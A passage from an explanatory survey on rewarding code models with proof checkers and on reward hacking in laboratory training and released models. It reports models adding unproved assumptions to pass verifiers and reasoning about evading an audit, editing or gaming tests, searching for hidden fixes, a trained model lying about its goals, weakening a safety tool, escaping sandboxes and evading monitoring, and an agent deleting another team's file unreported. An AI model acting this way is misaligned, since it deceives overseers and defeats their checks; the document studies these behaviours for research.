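$$s = \Omega - A - 3U + 2V$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the submission alters the specification, $U$ is 1 if it assumes something it should have proved, and $V$ is 1 if it verifies without doing either. Each is 0 otherwise.

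Suppose the first-position task has its three postconditions and two safety checks. A program that fails one postcondition has two thirds of the postconditions and all of the safety checks, so

$$\Omega = \frac{1\times\tfrac23 + 0.5\times 1}{1 + 0.5} = 0.78$$

| Submission | $\Omega$ | Penalty or bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One postcondition unproved | 0.78 | none | 0.78 |
| Full proof | 1 | +2 | 3 |
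| Full proof of an altered specification | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Proof that relies on an added assumption | 1 | −3 | −2 |

An agent that submits nothing receives a reward of −1.5. Without that penalty, the policy submitted less and less often early in training. Altering the specification can never score higher than an honest attempt, and adding an assumption scores lower than submitting nothing.

The obligation ratio doesn't distinguish a wrong program from a correct one with an incomplete proof. The last-position program, with suitable invariants, fails only the postcondition about earlier elements. The correct program also fails only that postcondition if it lacks the invariant about those elements. If the failed postcondition counts as one failure in each case, both programs get 0.78, although the last-position program needs a different algorithm and the correct one needs only one more line.

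The *integrity audit*, described earlier, determines $A$ and $U$. It checks thoroughly for changes to the specification because the original is known, but it finds unproved assumptions only when they use constructs on its list. Neither check shows whether the original specification was too weak.

At the start of training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. For the largest model, the share fell to nearly zero. But models can still cheat when an honest proof is impossible. In one episode, the task's specification could not be satisfied. The model identified this and added an assumption, and the verifier accepted the result. After the audit penalised it, the model's written reasoning discussed whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

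Ma and colleagues also trained models on *annotation repair*, where the program is correct and only the proof is missing. The reward for this task gives the most weight to invariants and also includes *hidden probes*, which are facts from a reference proof that the model never sees. The verifier checks whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove each probe. The training software inserts the probes as separate assertions rather than loop invariants, because the verifier may assume every invariant at the start of a pass through the loop, so a probe added as an invariant would help to prove itself.

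### Results on verified programs

The table shows the share of held-out DafnyBench programs that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B verified without failing the audit. The binary reward was 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Obligation ratio, penalties and bonus | 76.7% | 93.5% |

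On code generation, the new reward beat the binary one by 22.5 points, or 28 of 124 programs. Ma and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every attempt fails, which provide no training signal under a binary reward. That is probably only part of the explanation, because on annotation repair the new reward led by only two programs. The untrained model solved about two thirds of the tasks in both code generation and annotation repair, so such groups should have been similarly common in each.

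Partial credit should also help most on repair, since every program is already correct. With unit tests, partial credit made no reliable difference to the final result. The large gain on code generation may therefore depend on something besides partial credit. For example, the binary run also replaced the penalties with a score of 0, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Some of the 93.5% came from a second model. The researchers trained a copy to repair annotations, froze it and used it as a *proof specialist* during code generation. The specialist rewrote the annotations of each submission, and the agent received the higher of the scores before and after the rewrite. Without the specialist, the result was 88.7%, still far above the result with the binary reward, even though that run also used a specialist.

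Ma and colleagues evaluated the model on the held-out programs every five steps and reported the best checkpoint, so the figures are somewhat too high. The longest runs had more than 30 checkpoints. But Ma and colleagues selected the binary run's checkpoint the same way, so this is unlikely to explain the 22.5-point gap.

Unlike Tan's model, the agent also became better at recovering from mistakes. When its first submission failed, it went on to verify the program 38% of the time early in training and 54% late in training. One possible reason is that the agent had the whole conversation in its context, while Tan's model had only its latest failed attempt.

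Results on SWE-Proof, the benchmark based on issues from real Python projects, look even better but are less certain. Code generation rose from 56.3% to 100%, and annotation repair from 3.1% to 68.8%. Ma and colleagues describe held-out sets of 109 programs for code generation and 58 for repair, but no whole number of programs out of 109 gives 56.3%, and none out of 58 gives 3.1% or 68.8%. All of these rates would fit a set of 32 programs. If the set had 32 programs, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 91%.

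Claude Sonnet 4.6's published score of 95.4% is consistent with a test of 109 programs but not with one of 32, so the models being compared may not have been tested on the same programs.

Partial credit also has limits when a task is much too hard for the model. Models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters never verified more than 3.4% of the SWE-Proof repair tasks, and all of them finished training at 0%. Extending the 14-billion-parameter run to 120 steps didn't help.

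Ma and colleagues ran a fairer test on three versions of HumanEval that they had used neither for training nor for choosing checkpoints. After training, code generation scores rose from 67.9% to 92.4% in Dafny and from 40.7% to 54.4% in Nagini. Part of the improvement came from better use of the tools. Depending on the task, the untrained model ended between 2% and 13% of episodes without submitting anything, while the trained model always submitted.

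### Proofs and repository patches

A SWE-Proof program is a Python program separate from the project's code. It is written for Nagini and captures the behaviour the issue calls for. In a further experiment, the agent had to submit both this program with its proof and a patch to the project's code.

Nagini checked the program. The patch was tested with the project's own tests, which the agent couldn't see. The patch's score was the share of failing tests it fixed, minus the share of passing tests it broke, plus 3 if it fixed everything and broke nothing. This score was added to the program's score. The bonus for a complete patch was larger than the bonus for a complete proof because the model could already write most of the proofs. With equal bonuses, differences between proofs would have dominated the comparison within each group.

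Over 35 steps, the share of patches that passed the withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the share of programs that verified rose from 76.1% to 88.1%, though the two shares peaked at different checkpoints. At step 35, when the patches did best, 95 of the 109 programs verified and 79 patches passed, so in at least 16 cases the agent proved that its program had the required behaviour but submitted a patch that failed.

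The proof does not connect the program to the patch. An agent can understand what the fix should do and still edit the wrong file, miss a second place that needs changing or break another feature. Some of the failed patches may also be correct, because the issues come from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests reject some valid solutions.

The initial score of 76.1% is another reason to doubt the perfect score. The agent started this run from a checkpoint trained on SWE-Proof code generation, the task on which the best checkpoint had scored 100%. Having to write a patch as well could explain part of the drop, and so could a larger and harder set of programs.

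It isn't clear whether the proofs improved the patches. Ma and colleagues report no run in which the agent trained on the tests alone. Without the proof specialist, the share of passing patches went from 62.4% to a peak of 68.8%, with no reliable upward trend. With the specialist, the trend was statistically significant. But the specialist only edits proofs, and it's hard to see why that would improve a patch. Each condition was a single run, tested eight times on the same 109 issues, so chance could account for much of the difference.

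This experiment and SpecRL seem to be the only ones that train a single model with both tests and a proof checker. Ma and colleagues apply each signal to a different piece of work, while Huang and colleagues use tests to measure how strong a specification is after it has passed the checker. No published experiment seems to train one model with tests, a model grader and a proof checker together. Neither experiment trains the same model on the same coding tasks with tests in one run and proofs in another, which would be the most direct comparison of the two signals.

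### Cost and reach

Checking proofs takes longer than running most unit tests, but it wasn't the most time-consuming part of training in these experiments. Ma and colleagues allowed 30 seconds for each Dafny check and 90 seconds for each Nagini check. On 32 GPUs, a training step for the largest model took about an hour on DafnyBench. Updating the model took just over half of that time, and generating programs took about a third. Scoring, including verification, fitted into the rest, partly because the checks ran while the model was generating other programs. A full run took about a week. Tan's first run made roughly 200,000 verifier calls.

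Time limits can still cause errors. Under a 30-second limit, a correct program with a correct proof fails if the proof takes 31 seconds to check, though the same proof might pass on a faster machine. The reward then favors programs that are quick to verify, which aren't necessarily the fastest to run or the easiest to read.

The shortage of good specifications is a bigger obstacle. Yan and colleagues found only about 1,200 usable Dafny programs in public sources, so they had a language model produce another 16,300 by translating Python code and writing the specifications. They cite an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to specify 50 beginner-level programs, more than four hours each. Tan's filtered training set has 919 tasks, compared with 17,000 mathematics problems in DAPO's.

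A model can invent the training tasks. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a proposer writes specifications for Verus, and a solver writes programs with proofs that meet them. The solver's performance improved with more rounds and more generated tasks, and it also helped to have varied tasks suited to the solver's level. These specifications don't have to match what a person wanted, so a mismatch can't cause errors during this training. It can when the model has to solve a person's task, because someone then has to write a specification that matches the task.

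Most software is also written in languages or styles that these verifiers don't handle directly. The code experiments used Verus for Rust, Nagini for Python, and Dafny, which few projects use. Even with Nagini, Ma and colleagues verified a model of each fix and used tests to check the project's own code.

Skills learned in one verification language carry over to another to some extent. After Ma and colleagues trained their model only on Dafny, its success rate on the Verus version of HumanEval rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. But the model also had trouble with the unfamiliar syntax, and the share of its Verus turns that contained no action the software could carry out rose from 51% to 70%.

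## Reward hacking in laboratories' training runs and released models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained small models on tasks they had chosen for the purpose. AI companies train much larger models on many kinds of task at once, and outsiders rarely learn which reward shaped which behaviour. The evidence about these models comes from the companies' accounts of their own training and from tests of released models.

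### Companies' accounts of their own training

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that as the company's models became more capable, they became better at exploiting flaws in their tasks and rewards, and that some could carry out complex reward hacks in coding tasks. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers began to encounter reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for work such as software development. Neither statement includes a rate of reward hacking.

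ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news report, describes a statement that Anthropic published on 31 August 2026. In February, the company saw signs of reward hacking during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview and rolled back three days of training. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed them. An environment consists of a task, the software that the model works in and the scorer that grades the result. More than 10% of the environments had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings.

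Anthropic's figure is lower than the share of tasks that accepted a wrong patch in the Arctic-SWE audit, but the two aren't comparable because Anthropic's also includes environments that are simply broken. A share of environments also doesn't show how much of the reward went to hacks, since that depends on which flaws the policy finds.

### What a model learns besides the hack

Learning to hack might also change how a model behaves on other tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in a November 2025 study. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat.

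The model also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to follow safety rules. When someone asked about its goals, its written reasoning mentioned a plan to hack Anthropic's servers, and it then wrote a harmless-sounding lie. When the researchers asked for help with the safety study's own code, the model wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because training in one narrow kind of misconduct leads to other kinds.

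The researchers supplied hints, so the experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned to hack, but not how often a model would discover the hacks in ordinary training.

The study also tested remedies. After standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. More varied safety training worked, and so did preventing the hacks. *Inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions tell the model that hacking is allowed, greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against hacking increased it.

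One possible reason is that when the instructions forbid hacking and a hack earns the reward anyway, the optimiser reinforces disobedience along with the cheating. If the instructions allow hacking, the same program earns the same reward, but there is no disobedience to reinforce. Permission may protect the model's conduct elsewhere, but it doesn't change the scorer's false-positive rate.

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on 80 of the company's real environments in which hacking had occurred or seemed possible. In simulations, ITmedia reports, this model tried to break out of its sandbox (the sealed-off system in which it runs), attacked internal and outside computer systems, altered its own reward function and evaded safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor released models showed comparably dangerous behaviour.

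That before-and-after comparison links the misconduct to the training much more directly than a test of a finished model could. However, the researchers chose the 80 environments for their flaws, so the model was probably rewarded for hacking far more often than it would be in a normal run. Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking in training can teach a model to take a long series of potentially harmful actions to complete a task, but it doesn't regard reward hacking as the only cause of misalignment.

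According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model did no worse than the regular Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

| | November 2025 | August 2026 |
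|---|---|---|
| How the model learned to hack | Hints, then real programming environments | 80 real environments with known or suspected flaws |
| Conduct in coding or graded tasks | Weakened a safety tool | Attacked systems and altered its reward, in simulation |
| Conduct with no grader in sight | Lied about its goals | No worse than the regular model |
| What changed the wider misconduct | Permission to hack reduced it, warnings increased it | Announcing a grade brought it out |

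### Why the two results may differ

The two models may have learned to interpret hacking differently. Astral Codex Ten points to an earlier experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in general. The effect disappeared if the user had asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class. If the August model treated hacking as a normal part of being graded, hacking would have been less likely to make it dishonest elsewhere. Inoculation prompting relies on the same idea.

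The results may also be more alike than the table suggests. After training on human feedback, the November model behaved well in conversation and badly in programming, which resembles the August pattern. The August model, a version of Claude, may already have had similar safety training, which could explain why its misconduct stayed within graded tasks. An experiment that varied only the safety training would show whether this explanation is correct.

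A third explanation, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to a blogger called Nostalgebraist, distinguishes a model's reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, from plans that take many steps. Reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use because they involve no thought about consequences. A model carries out a long plan only where the plan serves its goal, and attacking a server to get a better grade is pointless if nobody is grading. This explanation fits the August result well but the November result less well, since lying about its goals in conversation earned the model no grade either.

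Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute investigated the November result outside Anthropic's production environments. The title of their report, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, suggests that they partly reproduced it. The wider misconduct may depend on details of the training that neither Anthropic study isolates.

The August result is in some ways more awkward for developers, because a safety test that doesn't look graded would have revealed no problem with that model.

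### Visible and held-out tests on large programs

Outsiders can't repeat a company's training run, but they can test a released model on tasks where hacking can be detected. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. They ranged in size from a JSON parser, with a reference program of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

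The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run as often as its budget allows. Each visible test checks one feature. The held-out tests combine features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out query does both. The held-out tests add no requirements to the specification, and the reference program passes all of them. If $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that a program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ the share of held-out tests, the *reward hacking gap* is

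$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$$

All the models could pass nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. For Anthropic's agent Claude Code, the gap between visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the strategy for choosing which draft to improve. Weaker models had larger gaps on average. More rounds of improvement didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew.

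The gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests also grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap across runs rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap on tasks under 10,000 lines was 21 points. On tasks over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

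Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of connections between features, which grows faster than the number of features. Ten features have 45 possible pairs, while 40 features have 780. But the longer tasks also had fewer tests per line of code, so the trend may partly reflect thinner testing. The short tasks had an average of 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines of reference code, or about ten per thousand lines. The long tasks had an average of 54 for about 45,600 lines, or just over one per thousand.

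A program can do better on visible tests than on held-out ones without reward hacking. One agent did game the tests, with a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. Other agents wrote features that worked separately but didn't share data properly, a mistake an honest programmer could also make. If each feature works in 90% of the situations that the visible tests don't cover, a held-out test that combines three such features passes only about 73% of the time. A program that passes every visible test would then have a gap of about 27 points without any attempt to game the tests. The gap therefore measures how much visible tests overstate a program's correctness, whatever the reason.

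On short problems, held-out tests seem to matter less. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) let agents hardcode answers or edit test files on contest problems. It found that a language model judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous hacks, and that held-out tests improved detection only minimally. The study's question was narrower than SpecBench's, because a program can fail held-out tests without being a hack.

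### Tests that contradict the request

Another way to separate hacks from honest mistakes is to use tests that no honest solution can pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that they conflict with the task description. They either replaced one expected result with a wrong one (a *one-off* change) or kept the correct test and added a second with a different expected result for the same input (a *conflicting* change). They instructed the model to follow the description and not to modify the tests. For SWE-bench, they removed altered tests that the developers' fix or an empty patch could pass.

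A correct program always fails these tests, so the pass rate measures how often a model hacks. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally hacked more on SWE-bench, although the newer Claude models in the study hacked less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. On SpecBench, more capable models hacked less, presumably because ability also helps an agent write a program that works. When no working program can pass, extra ability can only help the agent find a way around the tests.

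Zhong and colleagues sorted the hacks into four kinds:

- The model edits the tests.
- The program returns an object that claims to equal whatever the test compares it with.
- The program keeps a record of earlier calls and answers differently when the same input returns.
- The program recognises particular test inputs and gives them special answers.

On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their hacks, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four kinds of hack. Making the tests read-only blocks these edits and helped a lot with Claude Opus 4.1, but it can't stop a program from recognising the test inputs. Hiding the tests cut successful hacking to nearly zero, but also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks.

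On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, instructions to stop and explain any flawed test lowered GPT-5's reward hacking rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's rate was still 33% under the same instructions. On SWE-bench, letting the model hand a flawed task to a human lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These are all 2025 models, but the problem has continued in later ones. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, reports hacking rates on impossible coding problems of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. With a prompt against hacking, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20.0%, respectively.

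An impossible task in a training set would directly train the model to hack, because only hacks could earn the reward. An honest refusal would earn nothing unless the developer rewarded it separately. The flawed benchmark tasks described earlier are close to impossible when their tests require a function that the description never mentions.

ImpossibleBench can also test model graders, because it is certain which attempts are hacks. Language models that read records of the attempts caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench's repository tasks. A developer who used such a monitor to veto rewards would therefore still reward a large share of the hacks on repository tasks, and the monitor would also wrongly block some honest solutions.

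### Looking for answers that aren't there

In tasks built from real repositories, a model can sometimes find the official fix instead of writing one. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models try this on unseen problems, in an environment hardened so that the answer couldn't leak, and nearly every model did. Some searched the project's history for the fix, and some went on to inspect the version-control system's stored data or search the file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, and models differed in how often they tried and how far they took the search.

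The search brought no benefit in this environment, so the models must have learned the behaviour earlier. Gui argues that they picked it up in training environments that leaked the answer. This fits the theory of selection well, since the official fix passes the tests however hard the problem is, while few other attempts at hard problems are rewarded. But models could have other reasons to search. For example, they may have learned to do so from the writing of programmers, who routinely read a project's history to understand a bug. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same test on a model before and after its reinforcement learning.

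### Rates across current models

The most recent comparison, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a December 2026 news report, gives the high end of the range of cheating rates.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
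|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The cheating rates cover much more than gaming unit tests. They include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

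With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4%. The differences at the top of the table could therefore be due to a single scenario, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for that. Gray Swan (2026) also runs private evaluations for AI laboratories. It says that it pays for the public ones itself and keeps full editorial control.

CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives higher rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports an 11% probability of cheating for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Both benchmarks place Opus 5.5 among the models that cheat least and Grok among those that cheat most. But their rates for Opus 5.5 differ by a factor of almost three, so a developer can't use either one to predict how often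 the model will cheat on other tasks.

### What released models reveal about their training

None of these rates shows which reward produced the behaviour. A released model's behaviour depends on its pretraining, several kinds of reinforcement learning, safety training and the instructions it receives. Changing only the instructions cut GPT-5's rate on ImpossibleBench from 92% to 1%. A low rate might mean that the developer had good tests, penalised hacks during training, or taught the model to admit when it was stuck.

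The model may also recognise that it is in a test. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 through a simulation of an incident involving the earlier Mythos 5. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that Anthropic considers concerning. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because this was true, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

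SpecBench's agents can run the visible tests repeatedly, and the search strategy may keep whichever draft scores best. This process optimises against the tests during the task itself, so a gap can appear even in a model that was never rewarded for hacking. ImpossibleBench and Gui's environment come closer to measuring a habit of hacking, because the model has either an explicit instruction to stop or nothing to find. Even there, only a comparison of the same model under different rewards could show where the habit came from.

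### Model graders and proof checkers at scale

Where the companies' accounts describe the rewards, the tasks are ones that software scores automatically. The accounts don't compare tests with model graders or proof checkers. The closest cases are the two from DeepSeek described earlier, the run with a helpfulness grader and the probably invalid Lean proofs. It isn't clear that training had rewarded such proofs.

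The number of reported hacks depends on how much developers use a reward signal as well as on how easily a policy can exploit it. Suppose a company scores a million attempts with tests and 10,000 with a proof checker, and that 0.1% of the attempts scored with tests and 1% of those scored with the proof checker are hacks. The company will see 1,000 hacks of the tests and only 100 of the proof checker, even though the proof checker's rate is ten times higher.

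Hacks of a model grader may also be harder to notice. Astral Codex Ten describes the view of John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a model can hack an automatic grader outright but can only flatter or game one that applies a looser rubric. Some model graders have been hacked outright, though, accepting answers that contained just a punctuation mark. But a policy that flatters its grader would typically produce confident explanations or elaborate code, and a benchmark that checks for edited tests or stolen answers would count those runs as honest.

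Some evidence suggests that models take shortcuts with proof checkers before a proof checker has rewarded them for it. When Ma and colleagues began training released Qwen models on Dafny programs, some submissions already failed the integrity audit. These failures reveal little about the effect of proof rewards, but they suggest that a developer needs such an audit from the first step of training.
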